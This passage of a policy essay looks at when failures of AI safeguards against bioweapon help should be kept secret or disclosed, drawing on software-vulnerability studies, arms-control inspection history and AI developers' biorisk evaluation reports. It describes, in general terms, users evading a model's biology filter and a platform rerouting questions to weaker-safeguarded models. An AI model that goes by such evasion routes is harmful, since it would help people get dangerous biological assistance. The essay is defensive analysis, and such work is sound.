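Software security offers much better evidence on disclosure than biology does, because companies publish thousands of flaws and researchers can count the attacks that follow. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (2006), Arora, Nandkumar and Telang recorded attacks on 14 decoy computers during nine roughly week-long periods in 2002 and 2003 and matched them to 328 known vulnerabilities.

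Flaws published without a fix drew 0.74 more attacks per computer per day than flaws that stayed secret. Releasing a fix for a flaw that was already public cut attacks by 0.48 a day. When a flaw and its fix were published together, attacks appeared to rise by 0.25 a day, though that could be due to chance. A fix can show attackers where the flaw was. The first attack came an average of 16 days after publication if there was a fix and 40 days if there was not.

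These averages are fragile. Attackers used only 44 of the 328 flaws, and the first three of the eight comparisons between periods account for all of the 0.74. In a different analysis of the same data, publication added only about 0.11 attacks a day.

Disclosure may also affect the timing of attacks more than their number. Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared security flaws that received full disclosure with those that received limited disclosure. Full disclosure led to earlier attacks on more targets, but the total volume of attacks did not change.

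However, publicity also makes companies release fixes faster. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that disclosure makes a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. An earlier version of the paper, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006), estimated that instant disclosure brings a fix almost 29 days sooner.

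A rough calculation shows when faster repair is worth the risk of immediate publication. Suppose one hostile group already knows a secret flaw that the developer would take an average of 90 days to repair. If publicity makes repair two and a half times as likely each day, the average wait falls to 36 days. But if publication also brings the number of hostile groups to ten, they have 360 group-days of use instead of 90. Immediate publication reduces the exposure only if it multiplies the number of hostile groups by less than two and a half. For a safeguard against weapons misuse, there may well be no attackers who already know the flaw, and then immediate publication can only increase the exposure.

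Reporting a flaw privately with a deadline achieves much of the speed of immediate publication without the exposure. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, introduced deadlines because companies were taking too long to fix flaws. Companies fixed 1,629 of its reported flaws within 90 days and another 238 in a 14-day grace period. The team published the remaining 60, about 3 per cent, without a fix. Anthropic has also set a 90-day deadline for flaws it reports in other people's software, although new timelines will apply to reports from January 2027. The Forum's example of 12 months is about four times as long as the 90-day deadline.

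In 2025 Project Zero began a trial of announcing that a flaw exists before publishing its technical details (Willis, 2025). Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team publishes the names of the company and product, the date of the report and the deadline.

The newest evidence comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave a group of large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 to search for flaws in their own and open-source software. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports that these firms more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, compared with Chinese technology firms without access, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

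Although the firms disclosed more flaws after the launch, the number that attackers exploited within three months of publication stayed at about 6.5 a month. The share exploited within one month fell by about two thirds from its earlier level of 1.4 per cent, again compared with the Chinese firms. Mosk considers this fall no more than suggestive because only 13 firms had access. The counts rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise. Companies usually announce flaws in their own products together with a fix, so these results are mainly evidence that disclosing a flaw after fixing it is fairly safe.

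Secrecy protects less than it seems to if attackers find flaws on their own. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates that, on average, attackers now first exploit a flaw seven days before the fix. But the underlying records are poor. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) examined 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation and found evidence of a fix for only 15.7 per cent. Where they could order the two dates, the fix came first for 307 flaws and exploitation came first for 59. Many of the exploitation dates, though, record only when a catalogue listed the flaw, so attacks may have started much earlier.

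### How far the software evidence applies to biology

A commercial AI model is in one respect easier to repair than ordinary software, because the developer changes its safeguards once for all users. Software users have to install fixes themselves, and many are slow to do so, which leaves them exposed to a published flaw. A model's repair should also reveal less, because attackers can't take it apart to find the flaw, as they can with a software fix.

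A complete repair is harder to confirm for a language model's safeguard than for ordinary software. Programmers can often trace a software flaw to particular lines of code, but a safeguard has to handle every way of wording a request. A filter that blocks one wording may miss a close variation. Before anyone releases the method, testers should try variations on the repaired model, and other developers should have time to check their own models.

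Project Zero can accept publishing 3 per cent of flaws without a fix, because most software attacks do limited damage and companies recover from them. A method for getting serious help with a biological weapon from a model could contribute to a large number of deaths, which no later repair would undo. An attacker also keeps any answers the model gave before the repair. A deadline is still useful, but when it passes, the next step should be to inform a government or restrict the model rather than publish the method.

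Mosk's low exploitation rates are only slightly reassuring. Software attackers have limited time and choose among thousands of flaws, so most flaws go unused. Far fewer people are trying to build biological weapons, but any one of them would need only one working method. Researchers also cannot count attempts in biology as they count attacks on decoy computers. The software studies give good reason to delay publishing the details until after repair, but they cannot show how much danger the delay would prevent.

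### Where novices and models went wrong

One explanation for the null result of the Active Site trial was that text on a screen cannot replace hands-on skill. Another was that the models of mid-2025 were not good enough. The headline score fits both explanations, but better models would remove the second obstacle and might not remove the first.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), by researchers from SecureBio and RAND, re-examines the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. It concentrates on one task, in which participants had to choose materials and a method before doing the practical work. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly, but only 12 of those 56 (21 per cent) completed the task, which made the practical work look like the main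 obstacle.

According to the notebooks, many participants requested several materials, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. On their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials and another four used the right materials with the wrong method. Of the 29 who could have succeeded, 12 did, so the success rate at the practical stage may have been as high as 41 per cent.

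If all 60 people had used a workable approach and 41 per cent had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. Bad advice may therefore have prevented up to half of the group's possible successes at this task. This is an upper estimate because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory, and Rodriguez and colleagues note that those who chose wrongly might have failed later anyway.

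Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, and that the older models performed much worse on badly written questions. They expect future trials could show greater uplift.

The reanalysis helps defenders a good deal. A government that took the original result as proof that hands-on skill would remain a barrier now has reason to repeat the trial with current models, and to rely less on that barrier in the meantime. The reanalysis is also a warning to anyone who checks another state's tests. The original researchers reported their results openly, including counts for intermediate steps, yet one of those counts was misleading about what had gone wrong. Outsiders could not have discovered this without the notebooks.

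An attacker gains much less. Most would use the newest available model anyway, so a list of older models' mistakes is of little help. The post does explain the correct choices for this task, but the task was a harmless exercise. The 41 per cent figure is probably the most encouraging detail for an attacker, because it makes the practical work look more manageable than the headline score did. That is an attention hazard, but probably a small one, since the figure concerns one of several tasks and comes with a warning that it may be too high.

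A similar record could be dangerous if it came from work on a real weapon or explained how someone had solved a problem. Reporting that eleven beginners got stuck at a spring is fairly safe, but describing how the twelfth got unstuck would teach readers how to do it. Full transcripts contain both kinds of information, which is a good reason to let a few specialists read them and publish counts, as happened here.

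The hazard of these records also changes over time, even without any repair. A list of a model's mistakes loses most of its value to attackers when a better model replaces that model. A record of a practical difficulty stays accurate for longer, but experienced biologists already know most of these difficulties, so a state weapons programme would learn little from it.

### Anthropic's five biology cases

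Developers also collect failure cases from real use. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons development. The company said that, to its knowledge, no private company had published such evidence about its own platform before.

Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, the countries, and the specific agents and techniques. It did not withhold everything about the subjects of the research, since it named the virus in one case and the group of viruses in others. It reported how its safeguards had performed in some detail:

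| Type of work | What happened |
|---|---|
| Grant application for virus research, intended for a military institute | Anthropic's filter blocked the requests |
| Planning of virus experiments over several weeks | The researcher could use only Anthropic's weakest models, which gave limited help |
| Grant application for research on another group of viruses | Claude Opus 5 drafted it in about an hour, and the filter did not block it |
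| Two projects on toxins | Work went ahead largely unhindered |

The filter let the toxin projects through because Anthropic built it to stop novices from getting help with known weapons capable of catastrophic harm, and these projects concerned new compounds that could become medicines or weapons. A rule against publishing until the filter was repaired would have kept such cases secret indefinitely, because the filter was working as intended.

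Someone looking for gaps could learn from the report which broad kinds of work the filter is not meant to stop. This would not give a novice a method. It is useful to a skilled researcher, though they could learn much the same by sending a few requests.

The fix was incomplete in the military case as well. Anthropic banned the accounts in May and told government authorities and the affected AI companies. The operator of the platform behind the accounts regained access within days and changed the software to send biology questions to models with weaker safeguards. When Anthropic published the report four months later, it was still banning accounts linked to the group. A general description of the problem was still valuable because the problem also involved other companies' models.

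Anthropic withheld names mainly to protect the people involved, a reason that had little to do with weapons information. It said that they were working scientists, that it did not claim they meant harm, and that naming them or their laboratories could expose them to harm. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* similarly reports that the company was uncertain about their aims. In the document where it withheld these names, Anthropic did name the countries in six cases about conventional weapons: three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen.

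Withholding details to protect people who may be innocent is reasonable, but it limits what readers can conclude. In Gounder (2026), *Anthropic report*, the biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz says it is impossible to tell what relationship, if any, the research had to a state weapons programme. He would judge that from the researchers' publications, institutions and funding, most of which Anthropic left out. The researchers tried to hide their identity, perhaps because they worked for a secret programme, or perhaps because they were ordinary scientists who wanted a better tool than they could buy in their country.

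Disclosure by category therefore worked well as a warning. Other developers learned what kinds of evasion to look for, and governments learned that the problem was not confined to a few accounts. In a 30-day sweep of activity linked to what it regards as adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. But a state could not use a report like this to prove or disprove a breach of a ban, because inspectors would need confidential access to the identities and the underlying records.

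### Which records to protect, for how long and from whom

The case for strict secrecy is strongest for working methods of bypassing a safeguard and for accounts of how someone overcame an obstacle to building a real weapon. Most other failure records can be shared with inspectors immediately, and many can be published.

| Record | Keep it from | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Working method against a commercial model | Everyone except the developer, its testers and responsible authorities | Until repair and a successful retest |
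| Working method against an open-weight model | The public, and states that might misuse it | Until better models are freely available |
| News that a safeguard has failed | The public, if it would identify an unrepaired model | Until repair |
| How someone overcame an obstacle in dangerous work | The public and rival states | Indefinitely |
| Counts of errors on harmless tasks | Nobody | No delay |
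| Identities in suspected misuse | The public | Until an investigation establishes what happened |

A rival state should not receive a working method before the developer has repaired the model. It may have the skill to use the method within hours and, unlike a novice, may have laboratories ready to use the answers. Until then, a state could tell the rival's inspectors when its testers found the flaw, how serious it is and when the inspectors will receive the details, much as Project Zero announces a flaw before explaining it. After the repair, the inspectors can try the method themselves to see whether it still works.

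An open-weight model needs a different arrangement because there is no repair to wait for. Inspectors could watch a demonstration of the method on a computer that the testing state controls, without taking a copy. They would learn how easily the safeguard fails and could then ask whether the state should have allowed the model's release.

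## How states have used secrecy claims to avoid verification

Some items in a test file deserve protection, so a state may have a good reason to refuse to show them to a rival, but a state hiding a dangerous model could give the same reason. Governments have argued over such refusals for decades in talks about missiles, nuclear programmes and biological weapons. In several cases, archives, defectors or journalists later revealed what the refusing state had been protecting.

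### Why a secrecy claim is hard to challenge

The other side cannot check a secrecy claim without seeing the withheld information. Making the claim also carries little risk, because a state that withholds a score, unlike one that reports a false score, has said nothing about its model that later tests could contradict.

Secrecy claims protect states that cheat because honest states refuse access too, so a refusal does not prove cheating. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival is breaking a ban, and that a cheat would always refuse. If 60 per cent of honest states would also refuse, a refusal raises the chance of cheating only to 29 per cent, which is hardly enough to justify sanctions or leaving the agreement. In the earlier example of withheld scores, the same 20 per cent rose to 71 per cent because developers held back only one in ten reassuring results.

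When a state suspected of violating an arms agreement refuses inspection on secrecy grounds, its motives can be hard to sort out. The secrecy claim is genuine if the site contains valuable secrets and no evidence of a violation. It is a pretext if the site contains such evidence but no secrets worth protecting. If the site contains both, the motive is mixed, and even the state may not know which reason weighs more.

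A state may be using secrecy as a pretext to avoid inspection even when disclosure would be dangerous, because a real danger makes a more convincing pretext than an invented one. In judging the claim, it helps to know whether the other side offered a narrower inspection that would have protected the secret, and how the state responded.

### Coe and Vaynman's trade-off

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains many refusals of inspections without assuming dishonesty. Inspectors who check a military base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. An inspection thorough enough to reveal cheating can therefore expose other information that is useful in a war or an arms race. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off.

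In their model, one state might secretly build a weapon and another tries to catch it. The first state will keep an agreement only if it expects to lose at least as much by cheating as it would gain. If we leave out the discounting of future gains, the condition is:

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is how much more the two states together gain from the agreement than from its collapse. G is how much better off the cheating state is with the weapon than if it is caught and punished, and k is the cost of the attempt. λ also appears on the left because, in the model, a successful attempt always comes to light.

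Suppose λ is 0.2, S is 10, G is 40 and k is 1. The right side is then 7 and the left side is 2 + 8τ, so the agreement's transparency requirement is a detection chance, τ, of at least 62.5 per cent.

Openness also has an upper limit, the security requirement, beyond which the inspecting state would do better to use what it has learned in an attack or an arms race than to keep the agreement. If that limit corresponds to a detection chance of 50 per cent, below the 62.5 per cent needed, no agreement is possible, even though both states would prefer one. If a less revealing method of inspection raises the limit to 70 per cent, any detection chance between 62.5 and 70 per cent will work. If spies and satellites already provide 62.5 per cent, the states need no inspections.

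The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited the great powers' battleships without inspections, because battleships took years to build and were hard to hide. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspectors, because conscripts and civilian factories could quickly switch to war. Britain refused to admit any inspectors. Its Cabinet papers show that ministers and admirals feared inspectors would see how small its stocks of war material were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have doubted Britain's promise to help defend it.

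The British secrecy claim looks genuine, since officials gave the same reason in private. But the secret was a weakness, so keeping it also spared the government some embarrassment.

Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in three settings that together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics, but Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks at home can block an agreement only because the other side refuses inspections strict enough to satisfy them.

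In the model, both states know how much an inspection would reveal, so neither can use an exaggerated secrecy claim as a pretext. In practice, the state under inspection knows far more about its own secrets than the inspectors do, so it can exaggerate what an inspection would reveal.

### Soviet objections to inspection

For most of the Cold War, the Soviet Union treated inspections on its territory as a form of espionage. In a 1959 disarmament proposal at the United Nations, it accepted that inspections were necessary but warned that they would also reveal information damaging to security. When the United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating over intermediate-range missiles in 1980, the United States asked for inspections "anytime, anywhere", because these missiles sat on mobile launchers that satellites could lose track of. The Soviet Union refused, arguing that inspectors would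 learn the strengths and weaknesses of its other weapons.

American officials had similar worries about their own secrets. According to Coe and Vaynman, a 1951 CIA report recommended limiting inspections to protect American information. In the 1980s, US policymakers decided they could not accept their own "anytime, anywhere" proposal because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. This is good evidence that the Soviet objection had substance, because a government with the opposite interest reached the same conclusion.

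In the second round of talks, from 1985 to 1987, the United States proposed much narrower inspections, with access to only one missile production facility. A sensor there would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Both sides understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. The Soviet leadership dropped its long-standing opposition, and the two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987.

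Memoirs and accounts of Politburo meetings later showed why the leadership had changed its mind. It had concluded that the armed forces were resisting inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and that the proposed inspections would embarrass them but have little effect on the balance of power.

The evidence supports the view that the Soviet Union had mixed motives. It had real secrets to protect from unlimited inspections, but its armed forces also used those secrets to protect themselves from their own government. The reversal alone doesn't prove that the earlier objections were false, because by then the proposed inspections had become less intrusive and Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power. New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) lists leadership transitions among the domestic changes that can make arms control possible.

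The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1970s treaty that bans such weapons, but it secretly built cities devoted to developing them and insisted that the work was defensive. The full extent of the program became known only after officials defected. The convention gave other members no right to routine inspections, so the Soviet government rarely had to justify keeping outsiders away.

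### UN inspections in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors had to confirm that Iraq had given up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq repeatedly obstructed them, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of his security services. It objected that these visits violated its sovereignty and that the inspectors were spying for the United States.

In February 1998 the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, and Iraq agreed on a special procedure for inspecting eight presidential sites, with senior diplomats accompanying the inspectors. The visits took place that spring, but the wider dispute continued. The inspectors left Iraq in December, shortly before American and British air strikes.

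Inspectors' suspicions of concealment and Iraq's suspicions of spying both had a basis. Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme for years after the war, until Saddam's son-in-law defected in 1995. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam slept in a palace large enough to hide weapons work, and the office responsible for concealing the weapons programmes was also responsible for his personal safety.

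After the US-led invasion of 2003, investigators found that Iraq had no such weapons and had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Coe and Vaynman cite captured recordings in which Saddam and senior officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites connected with the regime's security.

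In the early 1990s Iraq was hiding a violation, and its complaints about spying were at least partly a pretext. By the late 1990s it had much less to hide, and its fear of spying was mostly genuine.

High-level American officials missed the change. They took Iraq's refusals as strong evidence of hidden weapons, in effect assuming that a state without weapons would hardly ever refuse. Some intelligence analysts, though, suggested that fear for the regime might be an additional motive. Coe and Vaynman argue that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. That conclusion depends on their judgement that the United States wanted to remove Saddam largely because of the weapons.

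The case also gives reason to doubt that a neutral inspectorate will solve the problem. The inspectors worked for the United Nations, yet one member state used them for its own purposes.

### Iran's military sites

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran provided for close monitoring of its reactors and centrifuge plants but not of its military bases, including those where Iran had reportedly tested the kind of explosives needed for nuclear weapons. Coe and Vaynman think this was a reasonable trade-off, because easy access to the bases could have given the United States targets for a future war.

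The best-known refusal concerned Parchin, a military complex near Tehran. In 2012 the International Atomic Energy Agency asked to see a building there that it suspected Iran had used for explosives experiments. Iran refused, saying that Parchin was a conventional military site and that inspectors had already visited it in 2005. Those visits had not included the building.

Iran accepted a narrower arrangement in September 2015. Iranian staff took samples inside the building while the agency monitored them, and the agency's director general made a short visit. By then, satellite images had shown extensive demolition and earth-moving around the building. The agency said this work had seriously undermined its ability to check what had happened there. In December it reported that the evidence did not support Iran's claim that the building had been used to store chemicals. It also concluded that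 Iran had carried out a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003.

Iran's general fear of giving away targets was reasonable. Israel, later joined by the United States, bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, although that does not show that inspectors had supplied any of the information. But during the years Iran refused inspectors access to Parchin, it altered the place there that they most wanted to see. A desire to keep foreigners off a military base would not explain this, so Iran probably had mixed motives, and concealment was probably a large part of them.

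### The American rejection of the biological weapons protocol

The United States has also made secrecy claims. From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have required them to declare relevant facilities and accept visits to some. On 25 July 2001, the American negotiator Donald Mahley announced that the United States could not support the draft, even with changes.

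In *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), Mahley objected that declarations and visits could expose sensitive work on defence against biological weapons and reveal commercial secrets, from a factory's total capacity to the layout of its equipment. He added that a company that used its right to restrict access might attract unfounded suspicion.

He also objected, for reasons unrelated to secrecy, that the protocol would not catch cheats. The United States alone had thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of relevant facilities, and inspectors would see only a small and nearly random sample. He said that even the most intrusive visits physically possible would not produce complete or accurate information.

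Industry strongly supported the secrecy claims. Brown (2021), in *U.S. Government Concerns With A Compliance Protocol*, quotes a letter in which the heads of three American trade associations for pharmaceuticals, biotechnology and animal health argued that the proposed visits would threaten companies' research and business operations without serving the convention's aims.

The draft already limited access considerably. A country would receive at most seven routine visits a year, each by no more than four people and lasting no more than two days. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, contrast this with the 22,000 inspections the US Food and Drug Administration carries out each year. They add that negotiators had, at America's request, reduced the number of biodefence facilities that states would have to declare, and that the draft did not require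 states to disclose any vulnerabilities.

Several governments had also tested whether visits would reveal secrets. Pearson and colleagues list 11 reports of practice visits between 1996 and 2000, mostly at vaccine, pharmaceutical and other industrial plants. The last two, in Spain and Australia, took place at biodefence facilities. Pearson and colleagues conclude that visits of the proposed kind posed minimal risk to commercial or national security information. But practice visits are a fairly easy test, since the host government arranges them and a hostile intelligence service would try harder to learn secrets.

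The United States held its own trial visit at a government-owned facility, where the hosts had to provide access while protecting confidential business information. Brown, who directs the treaty compliance division of the US Commerce Department, reports that the visitors learned only limited proprietary information. They became more suspicious about areas they could not enter, even though the hosts had offered alternatives. The trial also suggested that it was "almost impossible" to show that no illicit work was taking place. Brown thinks industry's concerns remain valid, so he had no reason to understate what the visitors learned.

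These results weaken the commercial claim but support Mahley's separate argument about catching cheats and his warning that restricting access can create suspicion. Mahley had been more optimistic about protecting secrets ten months earlier. He told Congress in September 2000 that inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention had not forced the United States to sacrifice sensitive information. He said "we are confident we can do so" about achieving equal protection in biology by the time a protocol was in place.

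Less than six weeks after the rejection, *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) reported on biodefence projects that the United States wanted to keep secret. According to the article, the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet-designed biological bomb that lacked a fuse and some other parts. Pentagon experts had assembled a small production plant from commercially available equipment to show how easily a terrorist or hostile state could do the same. The government had tested both only with harmless substitutes. The Pentagon was also planning to create a modified disease agent to check whether a vaccine given to American soldiers still worked.

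Administration officials told Miller and colleagues that a significant reason for rejecting the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention was to keep US biodefense projects secret. Many national security officials had argued that the draft would show adversaries America's most serious vulnerabilities. Under the protocol, inspectors could probably have visited a laboratory belonging to the contractor chosen to make genetically modified anthrax for one of these projects.

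The Pentagon disputed this account. *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* (Brugger, 2001) reports that when reporters asked whether the projects' confidentiality had anything to do with the rejection, Pentagon spokesperson Victoria Clarke answered "Absolutely not". But she added that the protocol's main problem was that it would make biodefence very hard, which is close to what the anonymous officials had said.

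The legality of the projects was also in dispute. The convention allows defensive research but bans the development of weapons, and government lawyers decided that the bomb model was defensive. A State Department official argued that the convention barred even a partial model, whatever its purpose. Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the US arms control agency, called the government's interpretation a "gross misrepresentation". James Leonard, who had led the American delegation that negotiated the convention, thought the secret work, as reporters described it to him, was "foolish, but not illegal".

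Mixed motives best explain this evidence. A list of attacks that a country cannot stop would help an attacker, so the biodefence claim was partly genuine. But secrecy also let the government avoid an argument over whether it had broken the treaty. It kept parts of the work from the White House, which never received a report on the production plant. The commercial claim was weaker, given the practice visits. None of this disproves Mahley's argument that the protocol would not have caught cheats, and a government that believed him might have rejected the draft even if it had no secrets to protect.

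The United States may not have been the only obstacle. Pearson and colleagues point out that more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states had spoken in favour of using the draft as the basis for a final agreement. But Mahley said that some delegations still wanted to delete the protection for commercial information or dissolve the groups that coordinate export controls, so a final text might have failed anyway.

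Secrecy also damaged America's position in later negotiations. A European official told Brugger that the United States would have been the first to object if another country had done such work, and that other countries could now more easily pass off questionable projects as biodefence.

### Biological weapons verification in 2026

The Biological Weapons Convention still has no system for verifying compliance. In 2022 its members set up a working group on strengthening the convention, with verification as one of seven topics. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over that year's review conference, said the decision broke a 21-year deadlock.

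CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that delegates had agreed 93.5 per cent of the group's draft report, formally or informally, by the end of the August session. That figure overstates how close verification is, because delegates were negotiating over what a further working group should discuss and whether any eventual arrangements could be legally binding. The United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding". Agreement on individual paragraphs also doesn't commit any state until every state accepts the whole report, and Iran and Russia had objected to parts of it in recent sessions.

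The group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December. A path towards stronger compliance and verification was still under discussion that day, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. Bencini had warned in August that without an agreement the whole process risked "imploding". Even if the group succeeds, a review conference in 2027 would still have to act on its report.

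In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system "that everyone can trust". He did not say what information it would analyse. CBW Events does not mention the proposal in its daily reports on the August session, so it does not seem to have played much part in the public negotiations there.

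The information a verification system used would matter more than its software. A system that searched scientific papers, trade records and satellite images would not need a state to grant access, much as satellites can observe missile silos without permission. But a laboratory can do prohibited work without publishing anything or looking unusual from above. A system that needed laboratory records would face the same objections about biodefence and commercial secrets that the United States raised in 2001. States would also have to trust whoever built and ran it, and after the CIA's use of inspectors in Iraq, some would suspect a system run by the United States.

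### The same claims applied to AI test results

The 2026 proposals for US-China dialogue do not ask either government to share uplift test results, so neither has had to refuse in that setting. If a ban on AI help with weapons led to such a request, a reluctant government could use the same arguments as in the cases above.

| Earlier claim | Version for AI test results | Where it would be most plausible |
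|---|---|---|
| Inspectors will learn about our permitted weapons (Soviet Union) | Results will show what our unreleased models can do in other fields | Elicitation details, scores for unreleased models |
| Inspectors will learn which attacks we cannot stop (United States) | Our threat models show which attacks we fear most | Full threat models |
| Visitors will copy our companies' methods (United States) | Rivals will copy our training data and software | Elicitation details |
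| Inspectors will help our enemies attack us (Iraq, Iran) | Rivals will exploit weak safeguards or approach our experts | Unrepaired failure cases, testers' names |
| Inspectors will see how weak we are (Britain) | Rivals will see that our models or tests are poor | Scores, study design |

The states in the earlier cases mostly cited their own security. A government withholding AI uplift results could make a more generous-sounding argument, that it is protecting the whole world from terrorists and that its rival is irresponsible for asking. In a confidential exchange, though, this argument depends on the chance of a leak, and it is far stronger for withholding an elicitation method than for withholding a headline score.

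A test file is also easier to divide than a military base. An inspector who walks through a base can't avoid seeing its layout, but a government can hand over a score, a sample size and an analysis plan while keeping its threat model secret. A state that withholds the entire file because one part is dangerous is therefore withholding more than the danger justifies. Testers could separate out the secret parts of much of a test file by removing pages, whereas engineers in the missile talks had to invent a sensor to separate the permitted information from the secret.

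Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests that secrecy claims will matter most for unreleased models. Rivals can examine an open-weight model without permission, as they could a battleship. An unreleased model is more like a missile on a mobile launcher, which outsiders may not find without help. Even open-weight models would be harder to check than battleships, because developers can alter or replace a model far faster than a navy could build a ship, so a check on today's model would soon be out of date.

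A government may not hold the results, because AI companies run many of the tests. The companies already withhold some details for commercial reasons, so a government could present a refusal as respect for trade secrets, much as the United States did in 2001. That argument would be less convincing in a country where the state can order companies to hand over their data.

China would have reason to worry about what the United States might do with Chinese results. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former senior US officials think AI talks with China benefit US national security. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, said in July that dialogue shows the United States where China is going with AI, including its "successes and failures". Without dialogue, she suggested, the United States would lose the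 chance to understand and exploit China's vulnerabilities.

Chu was arguing for dialogue, and she no longer speaks for the government. Still, Chinese officials could quote her remarks either as a sincere reason for refusing to share a record of failed safeguards or as a pretext for hiding a model that breaks the ban.

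## How to tell a justified secrecy claim from a pretext

An inspector who can't read what a state has withheld can still test its reason for secrecy by checking whether it also left out details that would help nobody build a weapon, and by offering to accept something less sensitive instead. Researchers have tried both approaches on AI companies, whose published reports omit much about their weapons-related tests.

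### Are harmless details missing too?

If a developer withholds details only because they are dangerous, it should still publish the harmless ones. A June 2025 review from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, shows how to apply this check. The review, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), covers what eight AI developers had disclosed about their tests for biological risk.

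Their clearest example is a trial, reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4, that measured how much the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25 per cent, and Anthropic's threshold for "significant additional risk" was five times that baseline, or 125 per cent. If scores could not exceed 100 per cent, the largest possible uplift was fourfold, and no model could have reached the threshold. The threshold might have been sensible if scores could go higher, but the card did not give the range of possible scores, so readers could not tell whether a model could reach it.

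Anthropic published neither the grading rubric nor the maximum score. The risk of misuse could justify withholding the rubric, but not the maximum score, which would not help an attacker.

Ho and Berg accept that developers face a real trade-off, but think fear of misuse is "unlikely to be the full story". They note that developers also often fail to explain what kinds of elicitation they used, whether it was sufficient, and who did the red-teaming. A developer could describe all of these in general terms without naming anyone or revealing a method.

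If a developer leaves out a harmless detail, the reason is something other than danger, but it could be carelessness. Anthropic's later behaviour suggests carelessness in this case. Its 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview published both the range of possible scores and the threshold, which a company trying to hide whether its thresholds were reachable probably would not have done.

The test is also biased against open developers. Anthropic described ten biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4, while OpenAI described four for o3 and o4-mini. Ho and Berg knew of no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had run any. Puzzling thresholds are visible only in published reports, so an inspector who looked only for gaps in those reports would be most suspicious of the developer that had published most.

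### Three reports compared with one standard

A checklist written in advance makes the comparison fairer. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, has 28 criteria. Its developers consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and changed or removed criteria that experts flagged as sensitive, so most of the information needed to meet the remaining criteria should be safe to publish. The standard covers only question benchmarks and assesses how well an AI developer reports a test, not whether the test was good or the model is safe.

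*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports appeared between April and June 2025, before the standard did. Reed and colleagues counted 23 criteria. Eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were partly met by at least one, and the remaining seven were met by none.

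The table covers three of those seven, two details that only some of the reports left out, and the missing score range that Ho and Berg noticed.

| Missing detail | Missing from | Could the risk of misuse explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Example question and answer | All three reports | Only in part, because the developer could redact the sensitive words |
| Full elicitation details | All three reports | Yes, for specific methods |
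| Results that would have changed the conclusion | All three reports | Hardly |
| Human experts' scores | Gemini 2.5 Pro | No, since the benchmarks' creators or other researchers had published them |
| Labelled confidence intervals on the virology benchmark | o3, Claude Opus 4 | No |
| Range of possible scores in the planning trial | Claude Opus 4 | No |

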